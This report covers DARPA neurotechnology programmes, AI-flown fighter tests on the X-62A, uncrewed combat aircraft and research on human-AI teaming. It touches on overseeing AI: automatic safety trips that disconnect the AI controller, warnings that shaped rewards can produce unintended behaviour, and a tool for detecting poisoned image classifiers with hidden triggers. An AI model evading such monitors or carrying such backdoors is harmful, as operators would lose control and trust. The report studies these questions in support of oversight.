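DARPA is more open about the system's limits, saying that it has only one channel and already produces data faster than ordinary digital computers can comfortably handle. In 2018, DARPA had asked for 16 channels under N3. Firefox would therefore work on two technical problems over three 12-month phases.

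The first task is to steer the laser beam so that it can read many places in the brain, perhaps with very small moving mirrors. The light source has a short coherence length, so returning light forms a useful pattern only if it has travelled almost exactly as far as the reference beam. Engineers can use this to select one depth and ignore most of the light from the scalp and skull, but they still have to move the beam sideways quickly and precisely.

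The second problem is the amount of computing required. In the rat experiments, an image of 64 by 64 points at 4,000 frames a second meant about 16 million measurements a second. Firefox would process the mixed light in analogue form before digitising it. For example, lenses can carry out some calculations as the light passes through, so the computer receives much less data.

DARPA changed the programme's goals within weeks of announcing it. HigherGov (2026), a website that tracks government contracts, summarises the 10 August notice, and The Sociable's *DARPA ‘Firefox’ to advance brain-computer interface speed, scale & performance* (2026) quotes the notice's main target. The amended notice is the latest version.

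| | First notice | Amended notice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of channels | 100 | "High-channel", with no number |
| Spatial detail | 50 microns | "Single-neuron" |
| Timing | 100 microseconds | "Single-neuron" |
| Meeting for researchers | 1 September | 21 September |

The new wording may be at least as ambitious about detail. A cubic millimetre of brain tissue holds thousands of neurons and would divide into 8,000 cubes 50 microns wide, so each cube would contain about one neuron, or a few. But "high-channel" could mean 50 channels or 5,000, and outsiders can't measure a team's results against it. The amended notice still mentions target metrics, so DARPA may put numbers back when it formally asks for proposals.

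Both versions are demanding. Meeting the original figures would require at least 10,000 measurements a second at each point, compared with 4,000 in the rats, and detail eight times finer than the spots over which RoaFiore and colleagues averaged. When APL joined N3, Blodgett said that noninvasive techniques "may never achieve single neuron detection", though they might make up for it by covering the whole brain (Johns Hopkins APL, *Operating at the Speed of Thought*). DARPA's description of its human recording refers to a small population of neurons, so it doesn't show single-neuron detection.

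Pedro Irazoqui, who manages Firefox, was one of the researchers on the rat study. He knows the method unusually well but also has more reason than most to believe in it. An independent partner will test what the teams build, which should help offset any bias.

The Firefox teams will deliver components and software, so the programme won't produce a working headset by itself. DARPA doesn't expect the teams to experiment on animals or people, and they don't need to know any neuroscience. This is a sensible way to attract laser engineers, provided that the human signal is as good as DARPA believes. If the signal is too faint for practical use, the programme will have spent three years building a scanner and a processor for it. DARPA could reduce that risk by publishing the human data before building the hardware, or by paying another laboratory to repeat the recording.

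### What the money bought

Codon counted at least 40 brain programmes in the 24 years to 2023 and put the grants at more than a billion dollars. The true figure could be considerably higher, because many of the programmes had budgets of $50 million to $100 million, and 40 of that size would cost between $2 billion and $4 billion. Even $4 billion would average about $170 million a year, a small part of DARPA's budget.

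McCarty and Cvitkovic call the programmes "remarkably successful", and many laboratory results support this. Besides the monkey experiments, the robotic arms and the memory prosthesis, they credit DARPA-funded scientists with speech decoders for paralysed people and brain stimulation that relieved severe depression in 25 people with epilepsy. Cvitkovic works on advancing neurotechnology, so he has reason to view the programmes favourably.

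Some items on their list need more caution. They report that researchers transferred a "memory" from one rat to another, which let the second rat do in seconds a task that normally took eight weeks to learn. Their source for that timing is a remark by DARPA's Geoffrey Ling at a DARPA event.

They also credit DARPA-funded scientists with developing optogenetics, a way of making chosen neurons respond to light. In October 2026 Karl Deisseroth shared a Nobel Prize for this work with two scientists at German universities (Inside BCI, *Nobel laureate Karl Deisseroth says light-based brain-computer interfaces will take a little ...*, 2026). DARPA can reasonably claim a part in that success, but several countries and funders contributed. Optogenetics uses light to control neurons, whereas Firefox would only read them.

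DARPA's influence is easiest to see in companies. Experts cited by Codon estimate that it has directly or indirectly funded about half of the American companies that make invasive neural interfaces. Its NESD program funded Paradromics, and Nia Therapeutics grew out of its RAM program. Musk met Berger before launching Neuralink, the best-known implant company, but one meeting and a donation are not enough to make Neuralink a DARPA project.

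A small number of patients are starting to benefit. About 50 people had received a brain-computer interface by late 2024, according to Johns Hopkins APL. Military Times' *AI-powered military neurotech* (2026) reported that by January 2026, people in Neuralink's trials who couldn't move or speak were typing words by imagining them. This is an enormous gain for them, but it comes from a clinical trial, and doctors can't routinely prescribe the device.

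Progress beyond trials is slow because medical devices are difficult to make and the first markets are small. A company might develop an implant for people with a rare form of paralysis, spend years testing its safety, and then have few customers. Song told Codon that companies really hope to sell to healthy people at home, "like an Apple Watch". DARPA doesn't support companies through this slow period because, he said, it leaves "once the tech matures".

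The military record is much weaker. Codon found that essentially none of the projects had led to a technology in wide use among troops or veterans. One of the projects closer to everyday military use is a $1.2 million Air Force study with Neurable, a company that sells headphones with EEG sensors for $500. The Air Force wants to know whether a similar headset could detect when service members are losing concentration. Neurable expects to finish development within about two years. Such a headset might alert a tired mechanic to take a break, but it wouldn't let a pilot command anything, and EEG, the recording method it relies on, is nearly a century old.

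### Reasons to continue, and reasons to doubt

Al Emondi, who managed N3, argued that drones, AI and cyber attacks could make future conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing tools. He suggested that a direct link to the brain might let commanders stay "meaningfully involved". Such a link would not necessarily keep them in control, but the argument explains why DARPA wants a device for healthy people as well as the wounded.

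The research also has a medical purpose, since a headset that could stimulate deep parts of the brain would spare some patients an operation. Useful results can take years. Monkeys were moving cursors through brain interfaces around 2000, well before paralysed people could type with implants, as some now do. If DARPA had judged the field in 2005 by the number of devices in use, it might have stopped funding the work just as it was becoming useful.

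McCarty and Cvitkovic attribute DARPA's persistence with brain interfaces to managers who liked the subject, rose to senior posts and hired others who shared their interest. Eight programme managers led most of the brain programmes the pair counted. Justin Sanchez, for example, started at least three programmes with budgets above $70 million and then ran the Biological Technologies Office from 2015 to 2019. A long run of funding is poor evidence that the idea keeps passing hard tests, because many of the people who approved later programmes already believed in it. But this doesn't show that the programmes were a mistake. Continuity helped RAM build on earlier experiments, and it let DARPA follow up N3's optical work.

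The case for brain interfaces in patients also doesn't easily apply to soldiers. Someone who can't move or speak gains a great deal even from an interface that types slowly and makes mistakes. A healthy drone operator has two hands and a voice, which are fast, reliable and cost nothing. A headset would have to work better than these, or do something they can't, while its wearer was sweating, moving and under fire.

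## What has been learned by putting AI in combat aircraft?

The US military has flown AI in a fighter jet against human pilots, tried to measure how much pilots trust it, and begun buying uncrewed jets that are directed by pilots in crewed ones. Public evidence shows that AI can fly a fighter safely through a close-range fight under test conditions. There is much less evidence about how well a pilot can supervise such aircraft.

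Much of this work began with Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which DARPA started in 2019. DARPA wanted AI to handle the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, while the pilot in the cockpit attended to the wider battle. That works only if the pilot trusts the AI enough to look away from it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains that DARPA began with dogfights because human pilots also have to master the basic manoeuvres before they move on to harder missions such as escorting other aircraft.

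### Learning by trial and error

DARPA first held a simulated contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, and eight teams each wrote an "agent", a program that controlled a simulated F-16.

The most advanced agents used reinforcement learning. The program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. The simulator ran much faster than real time, so an agent could fight far more dogfights than any pilot. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organisers' account, describe how APL trained its own agents:

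1. A new agent fights older versions of itself, usually the more skilled ones.
2. The software records how often the new agent wins and rates each version with Elo, a system from chess.
3. Once the new agent wins often enough, a copy of it joins the pool of opponents.
4. The next version trains against the larger pool, on a task slightly closer to a full dogfight.

The simulated guns fired no bullets. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. If d is the distance in feet, the damage was:

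damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

This gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet, so an agent gained most by shooting from close range. An agent lost if its altitude dropped below 1,000 feet.

An untrained agent rarely gets its opponent into the cone, so it has almost no rewards to learn from. Pope and colleagues, most of whom worked for Lockheed Martin, used expert knowledge to add smaller rewards along the way. They trained three specialist programs for different situations and a fourth to switch between them as the fight changed. Extra rewards speed up learning, but DeMay and colleagues warn that they can encourage behaviour the designer did not intend.

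### What the 5–0 result showed

In the final, in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's 16–4. Heron's agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. Luck is unlikely to explain either 5–0 win, because an agent evenly matched with a pilot would win five fights in a row only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵).

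The rules of the contest are a better reason for caution, because the agents always knew exactly where their opponent was, how fast it was moving and which way it was pointing. A real pilot has to work this out by eye and from imperfect sensors. APL gave Banger a virtual-reality headset meant to provide the same information, but it could do so only partially, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020). Heron's agent won mostly with very accurate shots as the two aircraft first met, which is probably when exact information helps most. Banger lasted longer in the fifth fight by manoeuvring hard, but still lost.

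The early simulations also had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent could therefore win with a turn that might have damaged a real aircraft.

Dogfighting is also a small part of modern air combat. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that most engagements now take place beyond visual range, where finding and identifying the enemy matters more than turning tightly.

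### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA had planned to test the AI agents on small drones before putting them in a full-size jet. It skipped that stage and saved at least a year by using the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022 four teams flew their agents in the X-62A against simulated opponents, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, reported no major problems but said there were "some differences" from the simulations.

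Shield AI, one of the four teams, gives an example in *Autonomy for the World*. Test pilots found that the company's agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a shot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added that limit to the training, and the company says that both safety and precision improved immediately. The aggressive approach would be unsurprising if the agent was trained with scoring like AlphaDogfight's, which gave more damage for closer shots.

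The live flights had much stricter limits than the contest:

| | AlphaDogfight simulator | X-62A flights |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest altitude | 1,000 feet, and going lower lost the fight | 10,000 feet, and going lower stopped it |
| Distance between aircraft | Guns worked from 500 feet | At least 1,000 feet |
| Strain on the airframe | No rule against breaking the aircraft | Rules in the agent's training, plus automatic limits |
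| Weapons | Simulated | Simulated |
| People on board | None | Safety pilots |

Engineers revised the software almost daily. They sometimes updated it overnight and flew the new version the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

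In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. The AI started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking, and then met the other jet nose to nose. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in just over a second.

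Hefron declined to say who won, because the results were secret. The 5–0 score therefore has no public counterpart from real aircraft.

### Keeping the AI within its limits

Engineers can't check a learned controller by reading through its rules, as they can with an ordinary autopilot, because the controller's behaviour comes from a neural network, a large set of numbers adjusted during training. ACE dealt with this by building safety rules into the training and adding protections that did not depend on the AI.

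The main protection was a system of "safety trips" that the Air Force had proved in the late 1990s, before AI was put in the aircraft. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. As the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. The trips allowed the school to rate every flight as low risk, even with "completely unproven robots" at the controls.

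The safety pilots could also switch off the AI themselves, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the automatic trips.

Twenty-one flights are also too few to establish that the AI is safe. If pilots needed to intervene on 13 per cent of flights, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of completing 21 flights without an intervention (0.87 to the power of 21). This calculation assumes that every flight used the same software. Daily revisions helped the teams fix faults quickly, but each one made the earlier flights weaker evidence about the current version.

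The flights are better evidence that the safety system works than that the AI inside it does. This matters for uncrewed jets, which have no safety pilot to take over. They can have automatic limits, but someone has to decide how strict those should be in combat, when diving below the permitted altitude might save the aircraft from a missile. In 2026 the Test Pilot School tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

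### Measuring a pilot's trust

The AI must fly safely, but pilots must also be willing to rely on it. General Mark Kelly, a former head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, warned that pilots would resist uncrewed partners unless they were completely satisfied that the aircraft were safe and trustworthy.

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory tried to measure pilots' trust in the AI in flight. It fitted sensors to the cockpit of the L-29, a two-seat training jet, and recorded test pilots' physical responses while they handled wider battle-management tasks and left the dogfight to the AI. *Automating Flight Control* explains that a safety pilot carried out the AI's commands, so the AI did not control the L-29 directly.

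DARPA also looked at where the pilot's head was pointing, because a pilot who keeps checking on the AI probably doesn't trust it much. Another possible measure of trust came from self-driving cars, whose developers count the miles driven between human takeovers.

Each of these measures is ambiguous. A pilot might look away from the AI because they trust it, or because the other task is taking all their attention. A racing heart could come from fear of the AI or from a hard turn. A pilot might also take over less often because they missed a fault, which is automation bias rather than well-placed trust. In the L-29, a test pilot may also relax because they know a safety pilot is handling the controls.

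SoarTech, a company that worked on the first phase of this research, built a model of pilots' trust from the physical data and records of how pilots used the system. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, its next step was to compare that trust with what the dogfighting AI could do. Without this comparison, researchers can tell whether a pilot trusts the AI but not whether that trust matches the AI's abilities.

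DARPA held a large trust test in simulators in January 2023 and planned calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. The main published result is from Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which ACE partly funded. They found that adding an "attention calibration" system improved pilots' overall performance, raised their trust and reduced their mental workload.

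Better performance with less effort is a useful result. Smith, a test pilot, and Schnell, who directs the Iowa laboratory, knew the problem well, but they also had a stake in the method's success, so it would be worth having another group repeat the work. The rise in trust is harder to interpret. It is an improvement if pilots had trusted the AI too little, but dangerous if they already trusted it too much.

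### Less perfect information

DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), addresses some of what the dogfights left out. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes plans for several agents to fight together with only partial information. The agents would also have to cope when conditions drifted from those in training, for example because an enemy changed tactics. It is unclear how far AIR had progressed by December 2026.

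As late as 2025, the AI on the X-62A had no access to real-world sensors. In tests that ended in April 2026, it used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet over eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The AI both flew the aircraft and locked on to the target, whereas in earlier tests a person had locked on while the AI flew.

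This removes part of the unfair advantage the agents had in 2020. Intercepting a training jet is still much easier than finding an enemy who is jamming sensors and shooting back. The Air Force expected to finish installing a radar in the X-62A by the end of 2026 and to start more elaborate tests early in 2027.

The change also means that the pilot watches the AI lock on to the target instead of doing it themselves. The pilot no longer has to look at the target first, and may only notice a mistake afterwards.

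### The jets that will fly with pilots

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. They would carry extra sensors and missiles, and go where the Air Force would rather not risk a pilot. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded the first production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and Anduril for the FQ-44A.

Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the Air Force has not yet chosen the software that will fly its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Six companies can compete for the work over six years, and three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, started first. The Air Force plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027. It can begin building the jets before choosing because it owns the basic software design that lets one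 company's program run on another's aircraft.

Shield AI is the clearest link between ACE and these aircraft, since its agents flew in the X-62A, but the same code won't necessarily fly in both. Gray argued that dogfighting was mainly a way to start testing AI in the air, and the methods for training, checking and revising an agent may prove more useful than the dogfighting skill.

The programme moved quickly in the second half of 2026:

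- In July Anduril's aircraft fired a live weapon for the first time.
- In October the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed one of Anduril's jets in flight.
- On 26 October several of the aircraft flew in formation under Shield AI's software and practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range.
- In November General Atomics' aircraft launched a missile from an internal bay at a digital target, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

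Both types were due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December.

The October flight with the F-22 shows how the Air Force intends to divide work between the pilot and the uncrewed jet's software. The pilot gave broad tactical instructions, and the software chose the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. A pilot might, for example, tell the jet to intercept an aircraft to the north without specifying a speed or a turn. This is closer to giving orders than to teaming in the strict sense. The decision to fire a real weapon falls under the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

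The Air Force wants more than 150 of these aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September 2026 it set a target of at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). If it has only a little over 150 at the end of 2030, it will need nearly 350 more within two years to meet the target.

The money also depends on the unfinished budget for fiscal year 2027. The Air Force requested $2.37 billion in that budget, with $1.37 billion for research and development and about $1 billion for procurement, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

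### How many aircraft can one pilot supervise?

The Air Force calculated the long-term total of uncrewed jets by assuming two for each crewed F-47 or F-35A in its plan, according to VPK.name's *ВВС США заключили производственные контракты по программе БАК CCA*, a Russian report on the production contracts. This ratio is a planning assumption, not a measured limit on how many uncrewed jets a pilot can handle.

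The October flights don't show how many aircraft one pilot can manage. The F-22 pilot directed only one. Shield AI did not state how many aircraft flew in the formation, and flying together under the same software mainly tests whether the aircraft can coordinate with each other. To find the limit, the Air Force would need to have the same pilots direct one, two and then four aircraft, introduce faults, and record how many faults the pilots caught and how well they flew their own jets.

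A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Write f for the share of attention that a pilot's own jet takes up, and a for the share that each uncrewed jet needs:

number of aircraft = (1 − f) / a

Suppose flying the fighter takes 60 per cent of a pilot's attention and supervising each uncrewed jet takes 20 per cent. The pilot can then supervise two jets (0.4 ÷ 0.2). Software that halves the attention each jet needs would raise the number to four. If the pilot instead distrusts the jets and checks them twice as often, the number falls to one. Trust therefore reduces workload, but a pilot can also free up attention by neglecting aircraft that need watching.

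These percentages are invented, and real demands don't arrive evenly. Two jets may need a decision in the same second, even after ten quiet minutes. If an enemy fires at the pilot, f could rise to nearly 1, which would leave the uncrewed jets with almost no supervision, probably in the middle of the fight.

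## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

Judged on results alone, a team of a person and a machine is worth having only if it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. A pilot who supervises an uncrewed jet, for example, is supposed to improve its decisions, but makes them worse if the jet's software would choose the right target more often without the pilot's corrections.

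Researchers call it augmentation when a human-machine team does better than the person alone, and synergy when the team also does better than the machine alone. Many studies check only for augmentation. That test is enough where the law requires a person to decide, because using the machine alone isn't an option, but it doesn't support the broader claim that people and AI decide better together than apart.

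### A hundred aircraft

Suppose a person and an AI system each look at 100 pictures of aircraft and label every one as friend or enemy. The person is right 70 times and the AI 90 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 | 7 |
| Person wrong | 27 | 3 |

The person and the AI agree on 66 pictures, 63 of them correctly, and disagree on 34. The person chooses whose answer to use for those 34. If they choose the AI's answer half the time, at random, they will get about 17 right, and the team will score about 80 (63 + 17). The person alone would have scored 70, and the AI alone 90.

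More generally, suppose the person accepts the AI's answer in a share q of the disagreements, with no sense of when it is right:

team score = 63 + 27q + 7(1 − q) = 70 + 20q

On average this score can't rise above 90, whatever the value of q. To beat the AI, the person has to recognise some of the seven pictures that only the AI got wrong, without rejecting its answers on too many of the 27 that only the AI got right. That means settling more than 27 of the 34 disagreements correctly, or about four in five. Settling all 34 correctly would give the best possible score, 97.

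In experiments, people and AI together sometimes decide better than either does alone, and sometimes worse than the better of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

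### The average result

Those two cases come from a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and found 106 suitable experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons.

The researchers used Hedges' g to combine tests with different scoring systems. This measure divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a small correction for small samples. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 means a gain of 6.4 points.

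In October 2026 the same researchers published a second meta-analysis, covering only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first study.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly older kinds | Generative AI only |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
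| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Number of results behind the row above | 370 | 171 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the team did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap looks larger in 2026, but the margins of error overlap, so this isn't good evidence that teamwork has become less effective. The comparison is also demanding because it picks the better performer after both have been scored, whereas a commander has to choose in advance and may choose wrongly.

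Results varied a lot around these averages. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams underperformed most clearly on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). The average for creation tasks, such as writing a document, was positive (+0.19), but it came from only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Drafting an operations order with GenAI.mil is a creation task, while telling a friendly aircraft from an enemy one is a decision task.

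Which of the two was better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the team beat both (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI (−0.54). In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it have little basis for that judgement.

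Human-AI teams have tended to do worse than AI alone on tasks where the AI outperforms people. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, which weakens the case that human supervision will become more valuable.

People and AI may decide better together when they divide the work. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 study gave each of them a separate part of the job in advance, too few to show whether this helps. In the 2026 study, teams that divided the work did better against both comparisons. The Air Force divided the work in a similar way when an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed jet. But researchers may have divided tasks that already suited teamwork, so experiments need to test directly whether dividing the work helps.

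Another weakness of the 2026 study is that AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The researchers acknowledge that an early mistake could affect every later stage. They also accepted only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced.

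### Did explanations help?

People might settle disagreements with an AI system better if they could see why it gave its answer. DARPA tested this in its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The most accurate systems of the time were neural networks, which even their designers struggled to interpret. Eleven teams developed ways to explain such systems, for example by highlighting the part of a picture that most influenced the result.

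About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Matt Turek, its second manager, summarised the findings in a July 2021 talk (Turek, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*). Users preferred AI that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough to require them. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. They could also make performance worse, because interpreting them took effort.

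Explanations improved decisions under some conditions. Those conditions are encouraging because explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, and a team can do better than the AI only by catching its mistakes. But explanations take effort to use, which is more of a problem for a soldier with a few seconds to decide.

Understanding an AI system is also different from getting the right answer. In one study, radiologists checked chest scans for a collapsed lung while also seeing example scans chosen to show how the AI made its decisions. They became better at predicting the AI's conclusions than at making the diagnosis themselves.

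A result from Carnegie Mellon University came closer to the full test. Researchers there built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which have been tampered with so that a hidden trigger, such as a coloured patch, makes them give a wrong answer. According to Turek, as of September 2020 a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

The two meta-analyses differ on whether explanations help. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In 2026 they found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations, but they reported this only for the comparison with people working alone. Explanations may have improved since the earlier experiments, or the newer experiments may have used harder tasks.

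### An adviser in the collapsed building

Explainable AI mostly concerned one person working with one system. DARPA had already looked at larger groups in Agile Teams, a 2016 programme to find mathematical methods for designing teams of people and machines. Aptima, which led work on Agile Teams, also took part in Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), Joshua Elliott's programme to build an AI coach for small teams.

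ASIST's third study took place in the video game Minecraft. Teams of three searched a partly collapsed building for injured victims and carried them to the right treatment area. The medic could diagnose injuries, the engineer could clear rubble, and the transporter moved fastest and could detect victims behind closed doors. Each team played two 17-minute rounds, with the first two minutes of each set aside for planning, according to *TRIBE* (2026).

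Six research groups each built an AI adviser that sent text messages to one or more players. The advisers could follow everything the players did and saw, but didn't know in advance where the victims were. They also couldn't rescue anybody, so there was no "AI alone" score for comparison. The fair comparison is with teams that had no adviser or a human one, and *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* confirms that the experiment included both.

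In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) examined which kinds of message went with better scores. They sorted the messages by content and correlated each kind's share of a team's messages with the team's score in the second round. A correlation of 1 would mean that share and score rose together perfectly, and −1 that one fell exactly as the other rose.

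| Kind of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Useful information, such as a nearby victim who is ready to move | 3.2% | +0.32 |
| Progress report, such as the time left | 6.5% | +0.25 |
| Encouragement, such as "Great job" | 30.2% | −0.24 |

The advisers least often sent the kinds of messages that were associated with higher scores. In one round, an adviser told the players 38 times in 15 minutes to keep going and do their best teamwork. This may have distracted them, but advisers may also have sent more encouragement to teams that were already scoring poorly. These correlations can't show whether having an adviser helped at all.

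A controlled test of a different coach gives better evidence that AI advice can work. The system in *Socratic* (2025) learned from recordings how teams behaved on a task, then advised new teams as they worked. Teams with the coach averaged 90.8, against 78.6 for those without it, even after the researchers subtracted points for time spent dealing with its suggestions. Scores also varied much less among coached teams, which suggests that the coach mainly prevented very bad results.

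Some teams may gain more from an AI adviser than others. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, a related analysis, suggests that high-potential teams are likely to view an AI adviser favourably, while other teams may not naturally use one. If so, an adviser could end up giving the most help to the teams that need it least.

### Triage without a right answer

Researchers can use the score in a rescue game to measure performance, but some military decisions have no agreed right answer. A medic with time to treat only one of two badly wounded patients may have to choose between one who will probably survive with help and one who is closer to death. Experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat, so researchers can't evaluate these decisions by counting correct answers.

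DARPA's In the Moment programme approaches the problem by asking whether an automated system decides as a chosen group of people would. Turek outlined this kind of test in the second half of his talk:

1. Researchers put a set of difficult scenarios to trusted human decision-makers.
2. They use the answers to describe how each person decides, for example how willing they are to take risks.
3. They give the same scenarios to the system and describe its choices in the same way.
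4. They score how closely the system's choices match the range of human ones.

A range of answers is more useful than a single model answer because good experts differ. Turek compared this with medical imaging, where radiologists draw different outlines around the same tumour. The method can also score a person working with AI, so in principle it could compare the team with the person or the AI alone.

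*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows how this can work for medical triage, the sorting of patients by priority. Each scenario offers several choices, which reflect high or low levels of an attribute such as risk aversion. A language model passes if it picks the choice that matches the level the researchers set.

The attribute can change who gets treated first. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief both need help. When the researchers set the system to weigh "moral desert" heavily, it chose to treat the person who had tried to stop the thief first because they had more "moral merit". The system followed its setting correctly, but most doctors would say a patient's character shouldn't affect the order of treatment.

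As that example shows, the value of close agreement with a human decision-maker depends on which human is chosen. A system that copies a medic will copy the medic's prejudices too, and its agreement with the medic does not show that more patients survive. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which DARPA funded under In the Moment, applies the approach beyond the battlefield, to choosing insurance.

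In the Moment also changes what it means for a person and a machine to work as a team. If the system decides as a particular medic would, the medic may not need to be there. People then use their judgement before the emergency, when they choose whose decisions the system should imitate.

### Testing teams without people

Experiments with human teams are slow and expensive. In May 2024 DARPA asked for proposals for Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams, as Bennet (2024) reported in *DARPA Issues RFI for Human-Machine Teaming Research Opportunity*. The request used AI Exploration, DARPA's route for small, fast projects. DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* describes a plan to use generative AI to create "digital twins", simulated people who work with AI systems in realistic settings. Researchers could then run hundreds of trials and look for problems before recruiting anyone.

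In *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), most of them from Aptima, used digital twins to study how trust develops. The FAIS Lab at William & Mary (2025) ran about 700 simulated rescue missions, each with two digital twins and one AI agent, and found that success depended heavily on how reliable the AI was and how readily the twins trusted it.

Both findings are plausible, but a simulation can reproduce its designers' assumptions. If researchers make one twin trusting and another suspicious, and the twins then behave differently, this confirms that the settings work. It doesn't show that real soldiers would behave the same way, partly because a language model playing a tired, frightened soldier doesn't experience fatigue or fear.

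Researchers can check simulated teams by comparing them with human teams on the same task. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) takes a step toward this by recreating an ASIST mission with 35 victims, for which researchers already have data from human players. If the simulations match human results on several tasks, they could help researchers decide which experiments are worth running with people.

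### Friend or enemy, in seven seconds

Automation bias is one reason a team can fall short of its better member. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

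Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times, then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

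People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident in it and grow more careful as they learn more.

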